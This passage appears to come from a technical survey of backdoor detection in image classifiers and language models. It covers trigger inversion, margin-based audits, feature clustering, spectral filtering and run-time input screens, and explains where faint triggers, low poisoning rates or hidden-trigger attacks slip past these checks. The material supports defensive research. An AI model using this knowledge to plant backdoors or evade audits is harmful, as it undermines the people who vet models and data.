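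A linear classifier shows where such changes come from. Adding v to an image changes its score by w·v, where w is the list of weights, and the amount is the same for every image. The shortest change that raises the score by a given amount therefore points along w. It redirects half of the source images when its length is

h_μ / ‖w‖

where an average source image has a score of −h_μ. This applies whether or not anyone poisoned the training data.

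The earlier worked example, based on the theory of Flynn and colleagues, gives an idea of the difference a backdoor makes. With the low-variance trigger and a training strength of 2, h_μ is about 0.45 and the alignment with the trigger is about 0.36. If the classifier gives no weight to any other direction, ‖w‖ is about 0.57. The changes that redirect half of the source images then have these lengths:

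| Change | L2 length |
|---|---|
| The planted trigger, used alone | 1.23 |
| The shortest change in the backdoored classifier | 0.78 |
| The shortest change in a clean classifier | 1.00 |

The search finds a change smaller than the real trigger, but only 22% smaller than the one it would find in a clean classifier. The reconstructed change mixes the trigger with the difference between the classes. Its squared cosine is about 0.40 with the trigger and about 0.60 with the class difference, so a picture of it would look more like the class difference. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the audit papers. A backdoor in a deep network can stand out much more, as it did in the CLIP models.

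Tao and colleagues searched a standard ImageNet model with no planted backdoor and found a change to 822 pixels, 1.6% of the image, that made the model classify 70% of unseen pictures of loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. Across eight pairs of classes, the changes covered between 432 and 822 pixels and worked on 62% of unseen images on average. They call these natural backdoors and attribute them to low-level features that are more common in some classes than in others. For example, if one person in a face data set always wears the same unusual glasses, the glasses may become a trigger for that person.

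They also tried universal perturbations that could alter every pixel value by up to 8/255. These redirected at most 14% of unseen images in the same eight cases. At least for this model, a change confined to a few pixels is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than an equally successful faint change across the whole image. However, each search used only 50 images, and a better search might have found more effective faint changes. On the clean Caltech101 model, a change of only 4/255 redirected 34% of images to one class.

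The usual approach of comparing classes works only if natural weak spots are similar in size and the planted one is clearly smaller. It can miss a planted trigger, as it did with the mask size of 50, or raise a false alarm when a class with no planted trigger is unusually easy to reach. The correction for confused classes helps only if the model already confuses them on clean images. The turtle and kangaroo example suggests that a pair of classes can have a natural trigger even when few people would expect a model to confuse them.

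An auditor can also test the reconstructed change on images that the search did not use. In the ImageNet experiments, the search aimed for 90% success on its own 50 images, but the natural triggers worked on only 62% of new ones. The success rate of a planted trigger should drop less, since the model has learned to respond to it on many images. But this test is useful only if the change is small. The Neural Cleanse masks for CLIP worked on more than 99% of test images even for classes with no planted trigger, because the masks could cover a large part of the picture.

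Popovic and colleagues treat every successful trigger as a vulnerability. This makes sense only if the trigger is small enough for an attacker to use, and it doesn't settle a dispute with a supplier. It also still requires a threshold, because clean models have natural triggers with success rates from a few per cent to more than 80%.

Repairing a backdoored model with the reconstructed change gives some evidence of whether that change is related to the planted trigger. Jindal and colleagues added the change to clean images, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained each backdoored model on them. The average success rate of the attacker's own trigger fell from 84.4% to 6.1%. It fell only to 64.6% after retraining on clean images alone, to 52.7% with random changes added, and to 47.0% with changes reconstructed for the wrong class. The reconstructed change for the target class was therefore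 closely related to the planted trigger, even where the two had different forms. An auditor with a suspect model cannot repeat this comparison, because she does not have the attacker's trigger to test. She can still retrain the model in this way, which barely changed average accuracy in these experiments (80.6% before, 80.8% after).

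## Looking for a class with abnormal confidence

Trigger inversion works best when the planted trigger has the form that the audit searches for. MM-BD (maximum-margin backdoor detection, written MMBD in some papers) looks for a class in which the model can become far more confident than in any other, and does not search for a trigger.

### The largest margin

As in CLIP-Inspector, the margin of class c on an image x is the gap between the class's score, g_c(x), and that of its strongest competitor:

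margin_c(x) = g_c(x) − largest g_k(x) among the other classes k

For each class, Wang and colleagues' method, MM-BD, searches for the image with the largest possible margin. It starts from 30 random noise images, uses the gradient to adjust every pixel value within the range of 0 to 1, and keeps the largest margin it finds. Unlike CLIP-Inspector, MM-BD uses no photographs and does not have to keep the changes small, so the auditor needs no clean images and does not have to guess the trigger's form or the number of source classes. The search takes about 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse on the same hardware. But it does not produce a trigger that the auditor could use to screen inputs.

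Wang and colleagues expect the target class to have the largest margin because its trigger is the same in every poisoned example, while ordinary class features vary, as birds do in species, pose and lighting. The network overfits to the repeated pattern, which raises the target's score and lowers the others. The researchers illustrate this with two-dimensional points in three classes, each with 500 training points. With 10 poisoned points, the backdoor worked 92% of the time and the target class had an abnormally large margin. With 100, it worked 99% of the time and the margin stood out more.

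### A linear argument

They also give an argument for a linear model, in which the score for class c is w_c·x. Suppose the model classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x from source class s, this means that

(w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ

where t is the target class. The same image with an additive trigger v has the target's label, so

(w_t − w_s)·(x + v) ≥ τ

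Adding the two inequalities gives

(w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ

The trigger with no photograph underneath therefore puts the target class ahead of the source class by at least 2τ, twice the margin guaranteed for a training image.

This does not yet separate the target from a clean class. If a and b are training images from two clean classes, the same addition shows that the difference a − b puts the first class ahead of the second by at least 2τ. But the difference between two photographs is usually large, while a low-power trigger is small, so the search has more room to amplify the trigger. A chessboard that brightens pixels by 3/255 could be made 85 times as strong before reaching the limit, and in a linear model its effect on the scores would grow by the same factor. By this reasoning, which goes beyond the paper's own, a faint trigger should be easier to find than a strong one that works equally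 well.

But a deep network may not respond in proportion to an exaggerated trigger, and the experiments show no such advantage. The bound also covers only the source classes, so in a one-to-one attack a third class could still score close to the target and keep the margin small.

### Testing the largest margin

The auditor now has one margin per class and has to decide whether the largest, r_max, is abnormal. She uses much the same test as in PT-RED, setting r_max aside and fitting a Gamma distribution to the other margins. If H(r) is the fitted probability of a margin below r, and K is the number of classes, the p-value is

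p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

She again flags the model if p is below 0.05, and she names the class with the largest margin as the target.

Suppose a model has ten classes, and the nine smaller margins have an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If the largest margin is 35, a clean class has a probability of about 0.0008 of exceeding it under the fitted curve. The p-value is then about 0.008, and the audit flags the model. If the largest margin is 30, the probability is about 0.013 and the p-value about 0.11, so the model passes. The cutoff is a margin of about 32.

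If the model is clean, the largest margin comes from the same distribution as the others, so leaving it out makes the fitted curve too narrow. PT-RED corrects for this, but Wang and colleagues describe no such correction for MM-BD. For example, if a clean model's ten margins came from an exponential distribution, the simplest kind of Gamma, and the auditor estimated its mean from the nine smallest without a correction, she would wrongly flag about 17% of clean models instead of 5%.

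MM-BD wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean models trained on CIFAR-10 (13%), 3 of 30 trained on German traffic signs, and none of 30 trained on CIFAR-100. These samples are too small to show whether the missing correction caused the false positives.

### What MM-BD finds

The table shows how often MM-BD detected a backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks and named the right target, with 30 networks for each figure.

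| Trigger | One source class | Nine source classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 87% | 90% |
| One pixel | 83% | 100% |
| BadNets patch | 90% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 77% | 100% |
| Blended noise patch | 87% | 100% |

MM-BD worked against every trigger type, whereas PT-RED found at most 23% of the backdoors with either of the two opaque patches. MM-BD was less reliable with one source class than with nine, which is consistent with the linear argument.

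Wang and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoors by capping each neuron's output. They set the caps as low as they could without much changing the scores of 20 clean images per class. This cut the success rate of the single pixel, in attacks with one source class, from 91.1% to 7.8%, but left the chessboard at 99.4%. They explain that the chessboard raises the network's internal activations only slightly above their level on clean images. Yet the target class still had an abnormal margin in most of these networks, so the margin search can detect the combined effect of a trigger that is faint in the pixels and weak in each neuron.

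### Two ways to fail

MM-BD assumes that a planted trigger can produce a larger margin than any genuine feature, but Yang and colleagues describe two situations in which the trigger may not.

MM-BD can fail when a clean class is very easy to recognise. If every image of a class shares the same distinctive feature, the network can overfit to that feature much as it would to a trigger. The class may then have an abnormally large margin, which causes a false alarm in a clean model or hides the real target class in a backdoored one. Wang and colleagues say that nobody has a general way to rule out these intrinsic backdoors. They suspect them in models that classify three-dimensional point clouds, where MM-BD found 7 of 10 backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean models. They add that a class with far more training images than the others could also cause a false alarm.

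The backdoor can also be too subtle to add much to its target class's margin. A set of clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 gives some idea of this. The paper describing them lists poisoning rates of up to 25%, which must be shares of the target class, since that class makes up only a tenth of the data.

| Share of target class poisoned | Attack success rate | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
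| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

Missing a backdoor that succeeds only about 10% of the time matters little, because a trigger with no effect can have the same success rate in a classifier with ten classes. A backdoor that works nearly every time after very little poisoning is a greater concern. Yang and colleagues therefore test their audit on backdoors planted with the lowest poisoning rate that gives a success rate of about 90%.

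### Removing the intrinsic features

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) starts from the observation that the target class gets its margin from both the trigger and the features of its genuine members, while a clean class gets its margin only from its members' features. If the search cannot use a class's intrinsic features, a clean class should lose most of its margin, but the target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

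The argument is exact for a linear classifier in which the weights of each clean class are a weighted sum of that class's training images. The target class's weights also include a poisoned image, part of which lies outside the span of the clean target images. For each class, the auditor looks for the input of length 1 that gives the highest score. With no other restriction, this input points in the same direction as the class's weight vector, and its score is the length of that vector.

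For example, a clean class might have weights of length 5, all of them intrinsic, while the target's weights have an intrinsic part of length 4 and a trigger part of length 1 at right angles to it. The target's total length is then √(4² + 1²), or about 4.12, so the trigger adds only 0.12 to its score. An audit that compares these scores flags the wrong class, because the clean class has the higher score.

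Now the auditor allows only inputs at right angles to every clean training image of the class she is testing. The clean class's score falls to 0 and the target's to 1:

| Class | Highest score, any input | Highest score, no intrinsic features |
|---|---|---|
| Clean class | 5 | 0 |
| Target class | 4.12 | 1 |

The trigger does not have to be completely separate from the intrinsic features. If the trigger part still has length 1 but its cosine with the intrinsic part is 0.6, orthogonalization leaves a length of 0.8. If the cosine is 0.9, it leaves only 0.44.

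This argument does not fully fit real classifiers. Yang and colleagues say that the assumption about the weights holds for the multiclass versions of two linear classifiers, the support vector machine and the perceptron. But the standard versions also subtract images of other classes from a class's weights, so a clean class's score need not fall to zero. In practice, there may also be no direction at right angles to all the images of a class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and only 3,072 values per image, so the images of one class probably span the whole space.

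### The mask and the penalty

The version for deep networks replaces the strict rule with a penalty. It uses the network's features at the last convolutional layer and only ten clean images per class. Here a(x) is the features of image x, and b is the rest of the network, which turns those features into class scores.

The auditor first learns a mask u for each class, with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. She chooses the mask that minimises the sum, over the clean images x of that class, of

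L(b(u·a(x)), c) − L(b((1 − u)·a(x)), c)

Here L is the classification loss, as in Neural Cleanse, and the multiplication is feature by feature. The first term is small if the features the mask keeps are enough to recognise the class. The second term lowers the total if the remaining features are not enough. Together they make the mask select the features on which recognition depends.

She then runs the margin search with an added penalty. For a candidate image z, the penalty is

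C(z) = average of max(0, cos(a(z), u·a(x)))

over the same clean images. The cosine is 1 when two lists of features have the same proportions and 0 when they are at right angles. The search minimises

−margin_c(z) + λC(z)

and the detection statistic is the margin it reaches. Yang and colleagues set λ to 400, which makes the two terms roughly equal in importance. The method gives up one advantage of plain MM-BD, since the auditor now needs some clean images.

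Other audits can use the same penalty. In Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, it applies to clean images with the candidate trigger added, so the search favours triggers that do not make those images resemble the class under test.

### Do triggers and intrinsic features separate?

CSO works only if the trigger's features differ from those of the target class. Yang and colleagues measured this in CIFAR-10 networks by calculating the average cosine, cut off at zero as in the penalty, between the features of various images and the masked features of clean target images. The table combines two sets of their measurements, both from the last convolutional layer.

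| Trigger | Clean source images | Source images with trigger | Clean target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard, 3/255 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| One pixel, 75/255 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 3×3 blend, 20% opacity | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Warp | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Clean-label attack | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Noise that varies with the image | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
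| Colour quantisation | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

They compare the last two columns and conclude that triggers generally correlate only weakly with the target's intrinsic features. The first column is a stricter test because it shows what the trigger changes. For the first six triggers, adding the trigger slightly reduced the overlap. The network classified these images as the target class even though they had not become more like its genuine members, which is consistent with CSO's assumption. For the last two, the trigger more than doubled the overlap, so the penalty will suppress part of the backdoor's effect.

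This may help explain why CSO detected colour quantisation in only 36% of trials, its worst result for an all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10. But it detected the image-dependent noise in 84% of trials despite a similar overlap, so other factors must matter too. Granziol's triggered images, by contrast, moved most of the way towards the average clean aeroplane in feature space. The networks and measures differ, so the results are compatible, but an auditor cannot assume that a trigger's features will stay separate from the target class's in every model.

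The features of images with faint triggers diverge from those of clean target images only in the later layers. At the fifth layer, the overlap between images with the chessboard trigger and clean target images was 0.40, the same as the overlap among clean target images. For the single-pixel trigger, the two figures were 0.40 and 0.42. By the last convolutional layer, there was a clear gap between the two overlaps for both triggers.

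### Varying the settings

The choice of layer matters in practice. Yang and colleagues tested different settings on a backdoor with a 3×3 patch as its trigger and one source class, planted by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. These tests concern a low poisoning rate rather than a low-power trigger, because the patch is not especially faint. Each figure comes from 50 trials (ten networks with five random starts each), so a difference of two percentage points is a single trial.

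| Setting | Backdoors found | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| Features from 9th layer | 74% | 88% |
| Features from 13th layer | 88% | 96% |
| Features from last convolutional layer | 96% | 96% |
| λ = 100 | 70% | 84% |
| λ = 200 | 90% | 90% |
| λ = 400 | 96% | 96% |
| λ = 800 | 96% | 90% |

With λ at 100, the audit detected backdoors only slightly more often than plain MM-BD, which detected the same ones in 66% of trials. Above 200, the value of λ made little difference. This helps auditors because they have no models with known backdoors on which to tune λ.

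Three other choices affected the results. Using one mask for all classes instead of one for each reduced detection from 96% to 88%. Letting the cosine go below zero reduced it to 70%, probably because the search could then lower its penalty by making the features opposite to those of the class, which doesn't help find a trigger. With only one clean image per class, the audit found 84% of the backdoors but wrongly flagged 30% of clean models. Using five images per class reduced the false alarms to 8%.

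The clean images do not have to be perfect. When 30% of them were mislabeled, the audit still found the patch in 90% of trials, and blurring the images did not change the detection rate.

### Words that favour a class

*CSO-LLM* adapts the method to language models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. A word that already implies the answer is the equivalent of an easily recognised class. In one example, the backdoor made a model classify negative reviews as positive when they came with the phrase "Tell me seriously." Among about 30,000 words and word fragments, ranked by how far each shifted the model towards "positive", "Effective" came first and "seriously" only 830th.

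The new penalty measures how adding a candidate word to a negative review changes the model's internal features. It then compares that change with the difference in features between the original review and genuinely positive ones. If the two point the same way, the word is probably just positive. With this penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. An auditor therefore does not need to list positive words to exclude.

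### Reading the weights of a vision transformer

Another approach, which applies to vision transformers, needs neither images nor a search. These models divide an image into square tiles and represent each tile as a list of numbers, with an extra list that summarises the whole image. Each layer adds its results to these lists. After the last layer, the model compares the summary list with one direction for each class.

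Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, first studied backdoors with known triggers. They averaged the change that a trigger caused in a model's internal activations, which gave a single direction, and then removed that direction from the weights. The trigger acted mainly through this direction, since removing it cut the average attack success rate across 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

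An auditor without the trigger cannot repeat this, so they propose a check on the weights alone. It rests on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut, in which an early layer writes directly towards the target class. For each class direction c and each early layer's output weights W, the auditor calculates cᵀW. A large entry means that something the layer detects pushes the model straight towards that class. Each class gets a score based on the entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold t, and the auditor then calculates

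Z = (highest score − second-highest score) / max(standard deviation of the other scores, t)

She flags the model if Z is above 3. The whole check takes about a minute.

The paper's formula counts the large entries, but its text describes adding up their values, and the choice can change the audit's result. Suppose t is 0.1 and only one entry in the whole model exceeds it, with a value of 0.12. Counting gives a Z of 1/0.1, or 10, so the auditor flags the model because of a single entry. Adding gives a Z of 0.12/0.1, or 1.2, so the model passes.

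Karayalçin and colleagues tested the check on models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It easily found backdoors with warping and colour-quantisation triggers. A faint pattern that varied from image to image was often borderline, and the check did not work at all for patches. The researchers suggest that a warp or a loss of colours leaves small traces in every tile, which the model can recognise early on, while a patch requires the model to find a particular pattern in a particular place.

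The check therefore seems to respond to how widely a trigger is spread across the image, not to how weak it is. The results also depend on the threshold and the number of early layers. The warp stood out under many combinations of the two and the image-dependent pattern under fewer, and an auditor would have to choose a combination without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues give no false positive rate for clean models, so it is unclear how much weight to give a Z above 3.

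## Checking training data and incoming inputs

In the audits described so far, auditors examine a finished model and have to work out what its trigger might be. Poisoned training data contains the trigger itself, though perhaps in only a few dozen images out of 50,000. The trigger also appears in the images sent to the model when somebody uses the backdoor. In both cases, the task is to separate triggered images from clean ones, and most methods use the network's internal features to do this because the pixels vary too much.

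### Activation clustering

A network poisoned to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign still recognises real speed-limit signs by their usual features. Given the stop sign, it responds to the sticker but also detects the features of a stop sign. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the two kinds of image should therefore produce different activations inside the network, even though they get the same label.

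This method is a version of the grouping check outlined earlier. The auditor runs the images from one class at a time through a network trained on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's output for each image. She reduces each output to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which splits data into components that are as statistically independent as possible. She then runs k-means with the number of groups set to two, which divides the images so that each lies close to the average of its group.

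This always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so she still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding:

- **Size.** With 15% of a class poisoned, the smaller group usually held almost exactly 15% of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two groups fit the data by comparing each image's distance from its own group with its distance from the other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap.
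- **Retraining.** The auditor trains a new network without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. For the digits 0 to 5, the new network assigned 90% to 98% of the removed poisoned images to their true class, and at most 1% to the attacker's.

They recommend the third, which is also the slowest. On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly into clean and poisoned, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels. On traffic signs it made no mistakes. But the experiments didn't test faint triggers or low poisoning rates. The triggers were a pattern of inverted pixels in the corner and a sticker like a Post-it note, and at least a tenth of the class was poisoned each time.

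### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of data but look for a direction instead of two groups. The auditor again trains a network on the suspect data and records the features of every image labelled with one class, this time from a layer near the end. She subtracts the class average r̄ from each list of features r, and finds the direction v along which the centred features vary most. Each image then gets the score

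score = (v·(r − r̄))²

Because the scores are squared, images at both ends of the direction score high. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images from each class and retrains the network from scratch on the rest. Per class, she deletes one and a half times the largest number of poisoned images she thinks a class could contain.

The method therefore filters the data but does not detect whether anyone poisoned it. If she allows for 250 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class, she deletes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. Even if she catches all 250, she loses 3,500 clean images, 7% of the clean data. This did little harm in the experiments, where accuracy after retraining stayed at about 92% to 93%. To decide whether there was an attack, she would have to inspect the deleted images or check whether one class varies unusually strongly along its top direction.

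Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with triggers that were a single pixel, a small X or a small L. In one case they added a grey pixel, which could pass for part of a cloud, to pictures of aeroplanes and labelled the pictures as birds. The two rows below show this trigger with different numbers of poisoned images.

| Poisoned images added | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images the filter left | Attack success after retraining |
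|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |

A network that had never seen poisoned data classified 1.2% of the same triggered images as birds, so filtering nearly removed the backdoor even in the run that left 57 poisoned images. In the other runs with this type of network on the standard ten classes, the filter left at most four poisoned images whenever the backdoor had worked more than 95% of the time. The filter did worst on backdoors that the network had only partly learned. This weakness is acceptable to an auditor if too few poisoned images remain to plant the backdoor again.

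The filter failed when the researchers applied it directly to pixels. They argue that training amplifies the trigger because the network needs it to classify the poisoned aeroplanes as birds. They also merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to make the clean images more varied, and the filter still removed all the poisoned cars from that class.

### How far the features have to move

Whether the top direction points at the trigger depends on two quantities: ε, the poisoned share of the images with that label, and Δ, the distance between the average features of clean and poisoned images. Along the line between those two averages, the poisoned images add

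ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the variance that the class would have anyway.

Suppose an attacker adds 50 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, and the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction. The poisoned share, ε, is about 1%, so ε(1 − ε) is about 0.0098. A trigger that moves the features by 2 standard deviations adds about 0.04 to the variance, which is far too little for this method to detect. With 64 features and 5,050 images, chance alone would make the most variable direction appear to have a variance of about 1.24. A trigger that moves the features by 20 standard deviations adds about 4, well above that chance variation.

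The formula does not include the size of the pixel change, so a faint trigger that moves the features by 20 standard deviations is much easier to find than a conspicuous one that moves them by 2. A low poisoning rate also makes triggers harder to find, because halving ε roughly halves the added variance at any trigger strength.

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate nearly all the poisoned images if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. That requires a shift of about 25 standard deviations for the 50 images above, and about 8 for 500 images added to 5,000. They did not try to find the smallest constant that would work, so a filter may well succeed with a smaller shift.

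Their own measurements suggest that it does. They report that adding the poisoned images moved the average features of the bird class by 6.2 units and those of the cat class by 7.3. The poisoned images in the cat class were pictures of cars with one brown pixel. If each class had 500 poisoned images, as in the paper's plot of the scores, they made up one eleventh of the class. Their average was therefore eleven times as far from the clean average as the whole class's average had moved, at 68 units for birds and 81 for cats. That is about 4.0 and 5.6 times the clean class's standard deviation along its most variable direction. This estimate is not in the paper, but it gives some idea of how far changing one pixel out of 1,024 can move an image's features inside a network.

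With the same shift and 50 poisoned images, the added variance would be 0.16 to 0.31 times the variance along that most variable direction. The trigger's direction might then rank second or lower, which is a reason to inspect several directions, as with the eigenvectors of the input Hessian. However, the network might not learn the backdoor from so few examples, since even 250 were too few for the grey pixel to work reliably.

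Clustering has a similar limit. K-means picks the split that most reduces the average squared distance between images and their group's average. Cutting a bell curve with a variance of 1 down the middle reduces it by about 0.64, while splitting off the poisoned images reduces it by ε(1 − ε)Δ², where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and Δ is the shift in standard deviations. Splitting off the poisoned images gives the larger reduction once the shift exceeds about 2.7 standard deviations with 10% of the class poisoned, or about 8 with 1% poisoned. This calculation ignores the independent component analysis, but it suggests why results with a tenth or a third of a class poisoned may not carry over to lower rates.

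Reports conflict on how well faint triggers can be detected. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that when the trigger is subtle, as with a single pixel on CIFAR-10, the features of poisoned and clean images do not separate well enough for clustering. Yet Tran and colleagues removed nearly all of their images with single-pixel triggers, and Yang and colleagues found that images with a one-pixel trigger had quite different features from genuine members of the target class. The pixel's brightness, the share of images poisoned and the method used could each explain the difference. An auditor who has the data can also use the blurring check described earlier, which does not rely on clusters.

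Natural triggers are even harder to detect. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to triggers found in models that nobody had poisoned. The silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets that included triggered images, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets. This is understandable because such a model never trained on triggered images, so its training did not particularly push it to represent them as a separate group.

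### Poisoned images that do not stand out

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) reported the best-known failure of spectral signatures in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. Their poisoned images carry correct labels and do not show the trigger. For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they mixed 100 poisoned images with 800 clean ones from the target class and used the spectral signatures filter to remove the 135 most extreme. They also specified which class was poisoned, which a real auditor would not know.

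| Class pairs | Poisoned images removed, out of 100 | Clean images removed, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 0 | 135 |
| One pair | 55 | 80 |
| One pair | 8 | 127 |

The filter caught no poisoned images in eight of ten cases, whereas removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15. In those eight cases, the filter must have ranked the poisoned images as more ordinary than the clean ones. Poisoned images made up 11% of the class, so a low poisoning rate does not explain the failure. Saha and colleagues attribute it to a lack of separation between the features of poisoned and clean images.

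The set-up also gave the network little opportunity to separate poisoned images from clean ones. In these runs, the network was pretrained on other data, and only its last layer was then trained on the poisoned set. Its features could not change in response to the poisoned images, so the amplification that Tran and colleagues rely on could not happen. The result applies most directly to the common practice of downloading a trained network and adapting its final layer.

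This attack is weaker evidence about low-power triggers because its trigger was hidden only during training. At test time the trigger was a visible patch, 30 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide, and it lowered accuracy on source images in the two-class tests from 98.7% to 43.7%.

Spectral signatures have since been applied to other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses them on models that process computer code, where backdoors worked every time even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Small poisoned shares are therefore a practical problem, though this result is not evidence about faint changes to images.

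### Blending and amplifying inputs

Discarding 7% of the clean images can be acceptable when filtering training data, but a run-time screen that stops 1% of clean inputs may already be too strict. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, such a screen raises about 100 false alarms for each real one, and somebody has to deal with them.

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, blends the incoming image with a series of other clean images and watches the model's answers. A clean picture of a dog mixed with a ship, a cat and a lorry should produce varied and hesitant answers. If a trigger dominates the model, the answer stays the same whatever is mixed in. STRIP measures the hesitation by the entropy of the model's probabilities p₁, p₂, …:

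entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A prediction that assigns 99% probability to one class and 1% to another has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. STRIP flags an input if the model's predictions on blends of that input with other images have an unusually low average entropy.

Blending also weakens the trigger. If x + αv is an input with an additive trigger and y is the other image, an equal blend is

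½(x + αv) + ½y = ½(x + y) + ½αv

so the trigger arrives at half its strength. In the two-class example based on the theory of Flynn and colleagues, the low-variance trigger needed a strength of about 1.2 to redirect half of the source images. After blending with another source image, it would need about 2.5. A trigger with strength to spare passes this test and gets caught. One that is only just strong enough stops working, the answers vary as they would for a clean image, and STRIP lets it through. The original, unblended input then reaches the model with its trigger intact.

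Even a faint trigger can be stronger than it needs to be if the network has learned it well. The other image's content could also mask the trigger, but photographs contain little fine chessboard pattern, so they would mask a chessboard trigger less than a uniform tint.

SCALE-UP multiplies an input's pixel values by increasing factors and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same, on the theory that answers caused by a trigger survive this better than ordinary ones. The effect on a faint trigger depends on how dark the image is. On a dark area with a pixel value of 51, for example, the 3/255 chessboard alternates between 51 and 54. Tripling these values gives 153 and 162, which also triples the contrast. On a mid-grey area, the chessboard alternates between 128 and 131, and tripling raises both values to the maximum of 255, which erases the trigger there.

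Even when no pixel values are clipped, multiplying them scales the photograph and the trigger equally. A two-class linear classifier with no constant term would never change its answer as an image was brightened, whether or not the image contained a trigger, because the score would keep the same sign. SCALE-UP therefore works only if the network responds nonlinearly to brightness and responds differently when a trigger is present.

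### Following an input through the layers

A third kind of screen tracks an image's features from layer to layer without altering the image. The features of a cat picture with a trigger for "dog" should be close to those of other cats in the early layers and to those of dogs in the later ones, while a real dog's features should be close to those of other dogs through more of the layers. An earlier method called TED measures this by ranking a set of clean images at each layer by their distance from the input and recording the rank of the nearest image from the predicted class.

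Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TED++* that these ranks can be misleading when there are few clean images and the features have many dimensions. An input can then be far from every clean image and still have a dog as its nearest neighbour, which gives it the best possible rank although it looks like no dog in the set. TED++ adds a limit on distance. At each layer, it selects the clean images in each class that are closest to the input (half of each class by default) and finds the largest distance between any two selected images of the same class. If the nearest clean image of the predicted class is farther from the input than this distance, the input gets the worst possible rank.

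With five clean images for each of ten classes, ranks run from 1 to 50. A real dog might have ranks of 9, 4, 2, 1 and 1 over five layers, and the triggered cat might have 12, 21, 50, 50 and 1. TED++ uses principal component analysis to learn the usual patterns in such lists from the clean images. It then reconstructs each new list from those patterns and flags the input if the squared error exceeds a threshold.

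Le and colleagues tested it with nine attacks on ResNet-18 and compared it with other screens. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and the average over all nine. IBD-PSC is similar to SCALE-UP but amplifies the network's internal activations instead of the pixels.

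| Screen | Patch | Blend | Warp | Patch for certain source classes | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| IBD-PSC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| TED | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| TED++ | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

TED++ has the best average, mostly because it does well on triggers that work only on certain source classes. TED and IBD-PSC both did better than TED++ on the blend and the warp, the two triggers in this table that cover the whole image. STRIP was slightly worse than guessing on the warp, which makes sense if blending ruins the warp and leaves the classifier's predictions as uncertain as they are for any other input. But STRIP also did poorly on the patch here and well on the same kind of patch on German traffic signs (0.95), so dilution of the trigger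 can't fully explain its results. The comparison does not vary trigger strength, so it does not show how these scores fall as a trigger gets fainter.

More clean images helped TED++. On the blend, its AUROC rose from 0.88 with two images per class to 0.92 with five, 0.97 with ten and nearly 1.00 with twenty. An auditor who can find 200 clean images instead of 50 should use all 200.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it overstates the performance of a screen that must rarely raise a false alarm. If the suspicion scores of clean and triggered inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a screen with an AUROC of 0.92 catches about 63% of triggered inputs when it stops 5% of clean ones, but only 37% when it stops 1%. Le and colleagues evaluate their method by AUROC and by the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Neither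 measure holds the false positive rate fixed. Fifty clean images are also too few to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate directly, since a single image is 2% of them.

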